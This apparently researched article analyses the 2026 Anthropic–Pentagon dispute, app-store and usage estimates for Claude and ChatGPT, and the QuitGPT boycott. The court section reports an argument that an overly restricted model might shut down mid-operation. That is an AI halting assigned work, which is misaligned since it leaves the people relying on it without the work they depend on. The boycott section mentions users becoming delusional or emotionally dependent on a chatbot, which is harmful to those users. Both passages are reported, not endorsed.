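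The customer backlash probably helped bring about these changes, but employees also applied pressure. Before the agreement, employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter supporting Amodei's position, and Altman later called a staff meeting to discuss the agreement.

### One label struck down, one upheld

Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the label covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post he wrote on the day of the label and OpenAI's deal. The dispute did not stop the public from using Claude.

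Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one version on 26 March and struck it down in August, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other version by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

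The majority thought Anthropic could count as a risk even without bad motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law was not meant for a contractor that openly and honestly enforces limits on its product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. The second label remains in effect for now.

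### Five days of estimates

Most of the figures on users that journalists quoted came from one blog post by a Sensor Tower analyst, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Its estimates for the United States are below, each given as a change from the day before. A dash means that Lee gave no US figure.

| US measure | Fri 27 Feb | Sat 28 Feb | Sun 1 Mar | Mon 2 Mar | Tue 3 Mar |
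|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – | – | +8% |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% | +480% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% | – | – |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% | – | – |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – | – | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% | – | – |
| Claude in-app revenue | +28% | +25% | – | – | – |

Claude reached first place in the US App Store on the Saturday. On the Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT, for the first time in Sensor Tower's estimates.

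Claude's downloads rose 37% on Friday, almost entirely before OpenAI announced its agreement, so the rise can't have been a protest against that agreement. If the rise was political, it was a buycott, with people rewarding Anthropic for refusing. Saturday was the first full day when people could also boycott OpenAI. Over the two days, Claude's downloads roughly doubled (1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07).

ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% on Saturday, but they had risen 14% on Friday, an unusually large increase given that they had been growing by an average of 2% a day. Saturday's downloads were therefore only about 1% below Thursday's (1.14 × 0.87 ≈ 0.99), and Sunday's were about 6% below Thursday's. Lee attributes the Saturday fall to the military agreement, and the timing fits.

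Claude was also climbing before the dispute became public. Lee puts it 124th in the App Store on 28 January. An Anthropic spokesperson told EMARKETER that it was 42nd on 8 February, the day of Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising, and in the top ten nearly every day after that. Lee puts it more than 20 places below first on 22 February, so that day must have been an exception if both sources used the same chart. Either way, Claude didn't have far to climb in the last week of February.

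### What a 295% rise means

Sensor Tower estimated that deletions of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, to nearly four times Friday's number. The figure compares only those two days, although 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* described it as growth over "a matter of days".

Sensor Tower did not publish the number of deletions behind the percentage, so how many people deleted the app is unknown. The extra deletions may have amounted to only a small fraction of 1% of ChatGPT's users.

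Lee compared the 295% jump in uninstalls with a baseline of 9%, the average daily percentage change in uninstalls over the previous 30 days. The baseline is not the share of users who normally leave. Steady growth of 9% a day would have multiplied daily uninstalls by about 13 in a month, so most of the 9% must come from daily fluctuations. For example, if uninstalls had alternated between two levels, an average change of +9% would require rises of about 52% followed by falls of about 34%. A 295% jump is still extraordinary for a series like that, but the fair comparison is with an ordinary bad day, when uninstalls might rise by half.

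In the same post, Lee reported a better figure that has had less attention. ChatGPT's average daily uninstall rate from 28 February to 3 March was 200% above that of the previous 30 days. "Rate" here probably means deletions per day, in which case deletions averaged about three times the usual number over those four days. If Friday was an ordinary day, the three days after Saturday must have averaged about 2.7 times the normal level, so the surge continued after Saturday, though at a lower average level.

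Lee gave a total of just over 5,000 one-star reviews for Monday. Working back from that total using each day's growth rate gives about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. Saturday's 775% increase was therefore fewer than 400 extra reviews, in a country where ChatGPT has tens of millions of users. Monday's increase was smaller in percentage terms but added more than 4,000 reviews. Even 5,000 one-star reviews are weak evidence of how many people left, since a reviewer can give one star and keep the app.

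### How many people stopped using ChatGPT

ChatGPT's daily user count is a better measure of changes in use than deletions. It fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, a combined drop of about 17%. Yet Lee also found that it was only 2% below the previous week. If ChatGPT normally has fewer users at weekends, most of the 17% was the usual drop from Friday.

The 2% is somewhat uncertain because Lee dates the earlier figure to 23 February, a Monday. If Lee compared Sunday with that Monday, the weekend might account for some of the 2% as well. Lee's estimate that ChatGPT's US web visits were 17% lower on Sunday than a week before is hard to use for the same reason, since people who use a chatbot on a work computer are likely to visit its website much less on a Sunday. The US military strikes on Iran on Saturday may also have changed how people spent time on their phones.

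A 2% fall in daily users could still be a large number of people. The figure also counts new users against those who left, and it misses anyone who deleted an app they had already stopped opening. But it rules out the impression readers might get from the headlines that a large part of ChatGPT's audience left over one weekend.

The difference in size between the two apps matters just as much when interpreting Claude's growth. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users worldwide rose 10% and ChatGPT's rose 3%. If the 60-to-1 ratio holds for daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many users as Claude that day, probably because the working week had begun.

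The same ratio limits how many people could have switched from ChatGPT to Claude. Claude's US daily users grew by about 27% from Thursday to Sunday (1.12 × 1.05 × 1.08). If all the extra users had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.5% of its audience. Apptopia's estimates show a much smaller gap between the apps, with ChatGPT at 42% of US daily chatbot users in February and Claude at nearly 4%. With those shares, ChatGPT would have lost at most between 2% and 3% of its audience to Claude. Some of the new users surely kept both apps, so the true figure was lower.

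### Android, other countries and Gemini

Claude's lead over ChatGPT was mostly on iPhones, and two reports put ChatGPT ahead on Android. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, found ChatGPT second and Claude fifth on Google Play, the main Android store, on Monday 2 March. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* ranks ChatGPT first and Claude fourth on Android in the US. The rankings may differ because charts change through the day.

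Firms that use models to estimate app downloads disagree by at least a day on when Claude passed ChatGPT across all phones. Sensor Tower put it on 2 March. Digital Today reported that Appfigures put it on 1 March. Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT was still ahead on both 28 February and 1 March. The exact day is therefore uncertain, but the firms agree that the two apps were close in daily downloads that weekend, which was remarkable for Claude.

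Claude's popularity also rose outside the United States. It was first among free iPhone apps in Canada, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg, according to Appfigures, and second on Android in Canada. The terms in dispute protected Americans from surveillance, so users in those countries had less directly at stake, though they may have objected to the military use of AI or to the Trump administration. Worldwide, ChatGPT's downloads fell 4% on Sunday and 3% on Monday, while Claude's grew by an average of 17% a day.

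Google's Gemini had no part in the dispute, so it offers a rough check on whether downloads were rising across chatbots in general. Its US downloads rose 9% over 27 and 28 February, compared with a typical 2% a day. ChatGPT's downloads had risen 14% on the Friday. Some of Claude's growth was therefore probably part of a general rise, perhaps because AI was leading the news, but it was several times larger than either rival's.

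Gemini is an imperfect comparison because some people leaving ChatGPT may have switched to it. It was also an odd choice for anyone who objected to military AI in general, because Google had its own contract to supply models to the military. Gemini ranked fourth in the App Store on 2 March.

Given the difference between Claude's growth and Gemini's, the dispute, or something else particular to Anthropic that week, probably brought in many of Claude's new users. Apptopia credits product improvements and advertising more than public support for Anthropic's stand, but the first week's data aren't enough to determine whether it is right. They also can't show how many people were responding to QuitGPT, an organised boycott campaign.

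### When ChatGPT regained first place

ChatGPT returned to the top of the US App Store on 9 March. 9to5Mac reported the change on the day that more than 30 AI industry employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. The change can't have come earlier, because Anthropic sued on 9 March, and TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026) already described it that day.

9to5Mac gives 1 March as Claude's first day at number one, but Sensor Tower, Apptopia and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* all give Saturday 28 February. If Claude stayed there throughout, it led for nine days.

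Rank follows new downloads, so ChatGPT's return does not mean that the people who had deleted it came back. Claude did not fall far, and was third on the morning of 19 March, just behind ChatGPT, when a CBS Sports app took first place at the start of the college basketball tournament (Hall, 2026, *March Madness unseats ChatGPT for top of the App Store*).

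## How long Claude's gains lasted and how much the dispute caused

Claude held first place in the App Store for about nine days, but its US audience kept growing for another three months. The audience peaked in June 2026 and had shrunk a little by August, but was still several times larger than before the dispute. It is less clear how many of those users came because of the dispute, and Sensor Tower and Apptopia give different answers.

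### Monthly shares from August 2025 to August 2026

Every month, Apptopia estimates how the leading chatbot apps divide up US daily active users. ChatGPT had 57% in August 2025 and, according to Apptopia, almost 52% in September. These are the months around the dispute, with changes in percentage points:

| Month (2026) | ChatGPT | Change | Claude | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | | 1.5% | |
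| February | 42% | −3.3 | about 4% | +2.5 |
| March | 38.7% | −3.3 | 10% | +6 |
| April | 38.1% | −0.6 | 13.1% | +3.1 |

Claude reached about 17% in May. The September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) put it at 16.6% in July and 14.4% in August. By then its daily users were 12.4% below their June peak, and its monthly downloads had fallen 57% since March, to 3.2 million. Part of the fall in downloads was general, since downloads of the eight largest chatbot apps were down 28% from their March high.

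Claude's share appeared to stall between May and July only because Apptopia added Meta AI to the comparison in its July edition, which lowered every other app's share. *GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) gives Meta AI 18% of daily users in July. Without Meta AI, Claude's July share would be about 20% rather than 16.6% (16.6 ÷ 0.82).

Apptopia's user totals look too low. It counted 1.1 million daily users for Copilot in March, when Copilot had about 10% of the total, which implies about 11 million for all seven apps and about 1.1 million for Claude. By the same method, Claude had about 1.7 million in August. But about a quarter of US adults, or some 65 million people, told Pew that they used chatbots daily. Use on computers explains only some of the difference. Apptopia's shares could still be right if it undercounts every app by the same proportion.

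Visits to Claude's website also rose over the same months, from an estimated 203 million worldwide in January to 824 million in April, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*. They stayed between 947 and 969 million a month from May to August. Most of the increase therefore came between January and April, a period that included the dispute but also the Super Bowl and several new Claude models and features.

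### Who stayed and who paid

If people had installed Claude only to make a point, many of them should have stopped using it within weeks. But Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using it, had been falling long before the dispute. According to Apptopia, it fell from 55% in August 2025 to 46% by December and 36% in February, when ChatGPT's was 25%. The dispute peaked in the last days of February, so it can't have caused that decline.

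The March figures are encouraging for Claude but less reliable. Among its power users, the tenth who spend the most time in the app, daily use rose from 98 minutes in February to 139 in March, and churn dropped to 12%. If most people who joined in March had barely used the app, the top tenth of the much larger audience would have included lighter users, and their average time should have fallen. But this measure varies a lot. Apptopia put it at 186 minutes in December, and by August it had fallen to about its January level.

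Similarweb found that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website rose from 25% to 45%. Its data end in August, and people who joined in March did not reach six months until September. The 45% therefore covers only people who joined in February or earlier, most of them before the dispute peaked.

Claude's app had the longest average use per active day in January, at 34.7 minutes, according to Apptopia. ChatGPT is ahead over a whole month, however. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of Sensor Tower's June report, gives about 215 minutes per user for ChatGPT and 120 for Claude, which had gained 40 minutes. Claude's users seem to open it less often than ChatGPT's and stay longer.

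Spending grew even faster than use. The data firm AppMagic estimated that Claude's apps earned $7.5 million from consumers in January and $97.2 million in July, according to 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Their revenue rose from about 3% of what ChatGPT's apps earned to 31%. In July, Claude's revenue rose 8.8% while its downloads fell 3.5%, so the growth came from people who already had the app. Protesters could use Claude for free, so people who started paying four months later probably found it useful.

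ChatGPT's mobile revenue also grew, by 28% between January and July, to $312.2 million. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but any lost subscriptions were too few to stop the growth. These AppMagic estimates leave out subscriptions bought on the web.

### Two firms, two explanations

Sensor Tower links the changes to the Pentagon agreement. Huang reports that US deletions of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at about 200% above the app's average. ChatGPT regained first place in the App Store that week, so people were deleting the app in unusual numbers even as its downloads recovered. Huang writes that many of those who deleted it "appeared to switch to Claude", but doesn't say how many or how Sensor Tower identified them.

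On 6 March, Apptopia wrote that Claude's success was "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns", not necessarily support for Anthropic against the government. It pointed out that Claude's rank and downloads had been improving since late January. That was a reasonable reading of the February data, but Apptopia did not yet have the figures for March.

Those figures fit its explanation less well. Claude's daily users rose 167% in March, and its downloads nearly tripled to 7.4 million. Tom Grant, Apptopia's vice president of research, described the rise as "a step function, not a trend line". Grant didn't name a cause, but a big news event is more likely than gradual product improvement to produce a sudden jump.

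However, March may simply have continued February's growth. Claude gained 6 percentage points in March, up from 2.5 in February, but its proportional growth did not speed up. Its share multiplied by about 2.7 in February, from 1.5% to 4%, and by 2.5 in March, from 4% to 10%. An app that spreads by word of mouth can grow at this rate for a while, because each new user may recruit others.

Such growth soon slows, which weakens the reply. In April, Claude's share grew by a factor of only 1.3. Without the dispute, growth might have slowed a month earlier, in which case the dispute caused much of March's gain. Four monthly figures are too few to show which explanation is right.

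### Why ChatGPT's decline did not speed up

ChatGPT lost about 3.3 points of market share in each of February and March. OpenAI announced its agreement late on 27 February, so almost all of the February loss came before it. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports a fall from 69.1% to 45.3% over the year to January 2026, an average of about 2 points a month, so both losses were larger than usual. But ChatGPT had also lost about 5 points between August and September 2025, months before the agreement.

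Claude gained 6 points in March without making ChatGPT's decline any steeper. Converting the shares into users helps explain how. Suppose the seven apps had 1,000 daily users between them in February. Apptopia estimates that the total grew by 5% in March, which would bring it to 1,050.

| App | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 420 | 406 | −14 |
| Claude | 40 | 105 | +65 |
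| Grok | 153 | 142 | −11 |
| All seven apps | 1,000 | 1,050 | +50 |

Even if all 14 users ChatGPT lost had gone to Claude, they would account for only about a fifth of Claude's gain. Other new Claude users may have come from Grok or smaller apps, and some were new to chatbots. A ChatGPT user who added Claude in March would also have increased Claude's count without reducing ChatGPT's.

The 14 is a net figure, and ChatGPT's downloads rose 8% in March, so new users may have offset some of the departures. If 34 people had left and 20 had arrived, the net loss would still be 14, and Claude could have taken far more of ChatGPT's users than the table suggests.

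Rounding could also hide a slight speeding up of ChatGPT's decline. Apptopia gave ChatGPT's February share as 42%, which could mean anything from 41.5% to 42.5%. If the share was 42.5%, ChatGPT lost 2.8 points in February and 3.8 in March. That one-point difference would be more than 2% of ChatGPT's daily users.

Revisions to the estimates are a bigger worry. Apptopia's January edition put ChatGPT's share of US daily users at about 35%, and its February edition put it at 45.3%. ChatGPT can't have gained ten points in a month when Apptopia also described it as losing users, so the firm must have changed its method or its set of apps. Sensor Tower's account has also changed. Huang's June summary puts Claude ahead in daily downloads from 1 to 5 March, starting a day earlier than in the firm's March estimate.

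### How many people really switched

Apptopia also estimates how many people use both apps, which is better evidence of whether users switched. It estimates that between January and May, the share of ChatGPT users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% to 3.7%, and the share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% to 65.8%. If most of Claude's new users had abandoned ChatGPT, the second figure should have fallen. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking users from ChatGPT on phones.

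The two percentages describe the same group of people, so they also give an upper limit on the number who switched. For every 1,000 ChatGPT users in May, 37 also used Claude. Those 37 were 65.8% of Claude's users, so Claude had about 56 users for every 1,000 of ChatGPT's, and only 19 of the 56 did not use ChatGPT. Some of those 19 had never used ChatGPT or had left it long before. The people who had moved completely from ChatGPT to Claude therefore equaled at most about 2% of ChatGPT's audience.

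But this calculation also casts doubt on the monthly shares. It makes ChatGPT's audience about 18 times the size of Claude's, whereas the shares of daily users make it little more than twice as large. Claude's users may open the app on more days than ChatGPT's do, but that could hardly explain an eightfold difference. Other estimates conflict. Moore's 14-to-1 ratio for August is close to the overlap figures, but Huang gives Claude nearly 14% of US users across app and web in May, which is closer to the monthly shares. Claude certainly grew, but the amount is less certain than the precise figures in Apptopia's table suggest.

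Some ChatGPT users moved part of their use to Claude without leaving ChatGPT. The July edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) compared the time users spent in an old app in the 30 days before and after they installed a new one. ChatGPT users who installed Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. In the other three pairs Apptopia studied, such as Claude users who installed ChatGPT, people spent more time in their old app afterwards. Apptopia measured time per daily user, which leaves out days when a person didn't open the app, so the real fall in ChatGPT use may have been larger.

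### Rival explanations

On 8 February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). Altman called them funny but dishonest and said OpenAI would not run ads the way they showed. Claude entered the App Store's top ten for the first time on 13 February, according to 9to5Mac, and EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* credits the campaign with an 11% rise in daily users.

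An 11% rise is small compared with the growth in a month when Claude's share more than doubled. The campaign may have mattered more by making Claude familiar. By mid-February, only 6% of US adults had ever used it, and viewers who learned its name from the Super Bowl ad knew what to install three weeks later. If so, the ad and the dispute each made the other more effective, so there is no single correct way to divide the new users between them.

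Huang reports that Anthropic's US advertising spending in the first quarter was 1,184% higher than a year earlier, and that OpenAI's was up about 800%. This gives some support to Apptopia's point about install campaigns. Similarweb found that paid ads brought only 0.46% of the traffic to Claude's website, but this is compatible with Huang's figures. Ads for a phone app lead to an app store rather than to Claude's website, and people who see a television commercial usually type the product's name, which Similarweb would count as an unpaid visit.

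OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT early in 2026, and the number shown rose more than sevenfold between March and May. Some users may have left because of the ads, and the app data would not show whether they left for that reason or because of the Pentagon dispute.

**New models and coding tools.** Anthropic released two new models in February, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better products are the most convincing explanation for the growth before the dispute, since the average time people spent in Claude's app had already risen 283% between June and December 2025. They also help explain why Claude kept growing in April and May, after the initial news coverage had passed. They explain the jump in phone downloads less well, because people mostly write software on computers. Lee found that Claude's US web visits on Sunday 1 March were only 6% higher than a week before, although its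 daily app downloads had roughly doubled in two days, so many of the newcomers that weekend were apparently phone users.

Around the start of March, Anthropic promoted its memory import tool and extended Claude's memory feature to free users. It had already added features to the free version in February. Few people would import their memories without some other reason to try Claude, but the tool probably helped people who were annoyed with OpenAI start using Claude. It is therefore both a rival explanation for Claude's gains and part of how the dispute contributed to them. The free features could have attracted people who knew nothing about the dispute.

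Gemini's growth best explains ChatGPT's longer-term decline. Gemini's share of daily US app users rose from about 13% to 25% between August 2025 and February 2026, while ChatGPT's fell by 15 points. These app figures leave out much of Gemini's audience. Tech Digest, citing Sensor Tower, reports that twice as many US Android users reached Gemini through the phone's own features as through the app. But Gemini's share stayed at about 25% from January to April, so it can't explain Claude's rapid growth in those months.

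Claude was popular in countries with little at stake in the dispute, which also suggests that the product mattered. In South Korea, it had nearly 1.5 million monthly users and had ranked second among AI apps for five months in a row, according to a September newspaper report, *국내 AI앱 1위는 챗GPT…추격하는 2위는* (주, 2026).

Claude's US share rose by about 15.5 points between January and May. If Claude would otherwise have repeated February's 2.5-point gain in March, and the dispute caused all of the extra 3.5 points it gained that month, then the dispute accounts for roughly a quarter of the rise, or slightly less. The true proportion could be higher if growth would otherwise have slowed or if people who joined in March recruited their friends in April, and it could be lower because new free features arrived at the same time. The dispute probably brought Claude a large group of users at once, while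 the product kept them and attracted many more. The dispute had a much smaller effect on the size of ChatGPT's audience.

### What a causal study would need

A better study would track the same people's chatbot use on their phones and computers from January until at least September. Researchers could then separate those who left ChatGPT from those who only added Claude, and see who later returned. OpenAI and Anthropic have exact records of their own users, but neither can see what a person does with the other's product. A large consumer panel could record how each person uses both products.

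The study would also need an estimate of what would have happened without the dispute. Other countries could provide one, because new Claude models reach most of them on the same day, while the dispute was mainly American news. Suppose Claude's daily users multiplied by 2.7 in the United States in March and by 2.0 in similar countries, and that growth had been about equal before. The estimated effect would be 2.7 ÷ 2.0 = 1.35, or 35% more American users than there would have been otherwise. (The 2.0 is invented.)

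Claude also topped the iPhone charts in Canada and Germany during the dispute, so people there were reacting to it too, and that comparison would underestimate the dispute's effect. Anthropic's American advertising would push the estimate up.

Comparing areas within the United States might work better. A new model is equally useful in Democratic and Republican areas, but a quarrel with the Trump administration should appeal more to Democrats. If Claude grew by the same proportion in both in March, the dispute probably mattered less than people would think from the headlines. Democratic areas also tend to be younger and more urban, so researchers would have to check how the same places responded to earlier Claude releases.

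Hourly data from the first weekend would help separate reactions to Anthropic's refusal from reactions to OpenAI's agreement. To learn why people switched, researchers would have to ask them soon afterward and compare their answers with records of what they did. Someone asked months later may remember a principled decision when they had mostly wanted to try a new app.

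## The QuitGPT boycott

Some of the people who deleted ChatGPT at the end of February 2026 were probably responding to QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that began before the Pentagon dispute, over a political donation. The campaign had a website by 3 February, more than three weeks before OpenAI announced its agreement.

### A protest about political money

In September 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Donald Trump. QuitGPT's organisers call the donation their "spark" in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. Their first Instagram post about OpenAI got 20 million views. QuitGPT's website described the organisers as democracy activists who feared that AI companies were contributing to authoritarianism in the United States.

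Their other main grievance was that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) screened résumés with a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The tool helped ICE hire staff and had no role in choosing whom to deport. But ICE was facing fierce criticism at the time, and TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes the connection as the last straw for some supporters.

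Very little of this concerned AI safety. The website also complained about advertisements, electricity prices, OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins and its efforts to stop states regulating AI. It came closest to safety in a passage on users who became delusional or emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but it did not mention AI escaping human control. The organisers promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop all donations to Trump, Republicans and the industry's political committee, a condition OpenAI could have met without changing its models.

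Some of the claims about money needed qualifying. Everything PR's *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) points out that the Brockmans gave the money personally and that OpenAI itself has not donated to committees like MAGA Inc. A ChatGPT subscription therefore funded MAGA Inc. only through Brockman's own wealth, if at all. QuitGPT called OpenAI's executives "Trump's biggest donors" based on one filing, and acknowledged further down the page that Crypto.com had given $30 million over the whole of 2025.

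According to Futurism, people could take part by quitting ChatGPT, cancelling a paid subscription or spreading the word. For those who still wanted a chatbot, the organisers first suggested an open-source one such as Confer, and added that "even Claude or Gemini" were better than ChatGPT. By 17 February, QuitGPT also listed Alpine and Lumo. It presented Gemini and Claude as the corporate options, without yet favouring Anthropic, and strongly advised against Grok.

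### What the Pentagon agreement changed

After 27 February the campaign made weapons and surveillance its main message. The Daily Star's *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises* quotes the website's new text: "ChatGPT takes Trump's killer robot deal. It's time to quit." Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reproduces a longer statement accusing OpenAI of letting the Pentagon use its technology for killer robots and mass surveillance. This accusation went further than the evidence, because OpenAI's terms listed both uses as prohibited. But critics had good reasons to doubt how firm the prohibitions were.

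The organisers still demanded an end to the donations, but now also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI maintained that it had already refused, so the two sides could disagree indefinitely about whether it had met the new demand. Public filings would at least show whether the donations had ended.

On 3 March, demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, FOX 4 reported in *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. The campaign was still active in June, when it was criticizing OpenAI over reports that the company had confidentially filed for a possible stock market listing, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

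### From 17,000 to four million

QuitGPT's running total grew quickly, but the organisers changed what they counted.

| Date (2026) | Total | What it counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 17,000 | Signed pledges by people who had cancelled or would cancel a subscription | TechRadar |
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Supporters, who could take part just by spreading the word | Futurism |
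| Start of March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, social media shares and website sign-ups | Farrant |
| First week of March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges to stop using ChatGPT and shares | FOX 4 |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data" | Tom's Guide |

The first jump, by a factor of about 41, is the most suspicious. On 3 February the counter was labelled "have joined the boycott". By 17 February the label was "have taken action as part of the boycott", which a footnote defined as sharing on social media or joining on the website. Much of the increase probably came from including the shares.

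The organisers' total may include people who have never used ChatGPT, since anyone can share a post. Someone who signs the petition, shares two posts and deletes the app might be counted several times, depending on how the organisers combined their sources. If "app usage data" means estimates of lost users, the total also includes people who left because they preferred Gemini.

Several outlets nevertheless reported the totals as departures or cancelled subscriptions. The Week's *Why users are mass cancelling their ChatGPT subscriptions* (2026) described the 1.5 million as people who had cancelled. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported 2.5 million participants, of whom 1.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported that 2.5 million users had "already left", although it also explained that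 the figure includes pledges and shares.

Another error was the claim that all 1.5 million were protesting against the Pentagon agreement, which appears in an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). At least 700,000 of them, nearly half, were counted before the agreement existed.

In an interview with Psst.org, the organisers claimed 4.5 million participants but only "over 200,000" cancelled subscriptions. Psst.org had not verified either number. It wrote in its introduction to the interview that the campaign had got over four million people to cancel, about twenty times the organisers' figure.

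On 27 February, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. Even if all 2.5 million participants had been users and had left, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3% of its weekly users. The 200,000 cancellations would be 0.4% of subscribers. At $20 a month each, they would cost OpenAI $4 million a month, or about 0.2% of the $2 billion in monthly revenue reported in Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month*.

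OpenAI also expected January and February to be its best months for new subscribers. The organisers' estimate could still be right, because a company can gain and lose many subscribers in the same month. The later funding announcement again gave "more than 50 million", which is too rounded to show a loss of 200,000.

The organisers' claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion is harder to believe. OpenAI was privately held, so it had no daily share price. The claimed loss also equals $7,500 for each cancelled subscription, which is what a subscriber paying $20 a month would spend in about 31 years.

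### What research on boycotts finds

Boycotts usually have little effect on sales. Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, gives two reasons in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*: shoppers buy out of habit, so people who denounce a company in public may keep buying from it, and many boycotters were never its customers. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, weren't buying much fried chicken. In TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026), a pollster similarly complained that the people who call themselves anti-AI are using it.

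Yet companies do sometimes give in. King studied 133 American boycotts of 177 companies from 1990 to 2005, and about a quarter won some concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). All 133 had appeared in at least one of five big newspapers. Boycotts that no newspaper covered probably won concessions less often, so the rate for boycotts in general is likely lower than a quarter.

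*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) found that demonstrations and celebrity supporters brought boycotts more coverage but had no direct effect on the company's share price. However, each day of national coverage was associated with a further fall in the share price, averaging 0.7%.

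King found that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition. This suggests that QuitGPT's participation count mattered mainly as something for journalists to report. But these findings are correlations, and newspapers may write more about boycotts over serious grievances, which could make a company give way even without coverage.

The best measurement of what customers do during a boycott comes from a study of Goya, a large Latin food company. In July 2020, Goya's chief executive praised Trump at the White House. Trump's opponents called for a boycott, while his supporters urged people to buy Goya products. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) used consumers' purchase records to measure the net effect. Although the boycott dominated social media and the news, Goya's sales rose by 22%. The increase disappeared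 within three weeks.

Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) describes data from 33,486 households. Goya's sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, and 16.9% of its buyers in the first two weeks were new to the brand. Latino customers, the company's most valuable, did not cut back. According to SciTechDaily, the boycott modestly reduced sales in heavily Democratic counties for up to eight weeks. This effect lasted longer than the buycott but was too weak to offset it.

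Tuchman thinks the Goya boycott was bound to be weaker than the buycott, because only 7% of American households bought Goya regularly and could stop, while anyone could start. With chatbots, many people could join either side, because ChatGPT had a huge audience that could leave and almost nobody already used Claude. Goya's boycotters and buycotters also pushed one company's sales in opposite directions, whereas a person who switched from ChatGPT to Claude boycotted one company and buycotted another.

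Claude's growth also lasted much longer than Goya's, perhaps because Goya's beans were much like other brands' and its new customers had to choose them again on every shopping trip.

### Is ChatGPT a good target?

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman makes the fullest case for the boycott in *Quit ChatGPT* (2026). He argues that the most effective consumer boycotts are narrow and easy. QuitGPT targets one company, and cancelling takes ten seconds. He contrasts this with campaigns against Facebook, where leaving meant losing one's friends and photographs, and Amazon, which many Americans can hardly avoid. In Resist and Unsubscribe, a much broader campaign, the marketing professor Scott Galloway asked people to drop products from ten technology companies (Fortune, 2026). QuitGPT's organisers say he later narrowed it to ChatGPT, partly because of them.

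Bregman chose the right target, but he is too optimistic about how easy it is to boycott. Cancelling takes seconds, but TechRadar notes that people who rely on ChatGPT at work give up much more than someone who changes brands of soft drink. His main historical example, the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, is also a poor guide. It lasted 381 days and ended after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against segregated buses, so lost fares alone don't explain its success.

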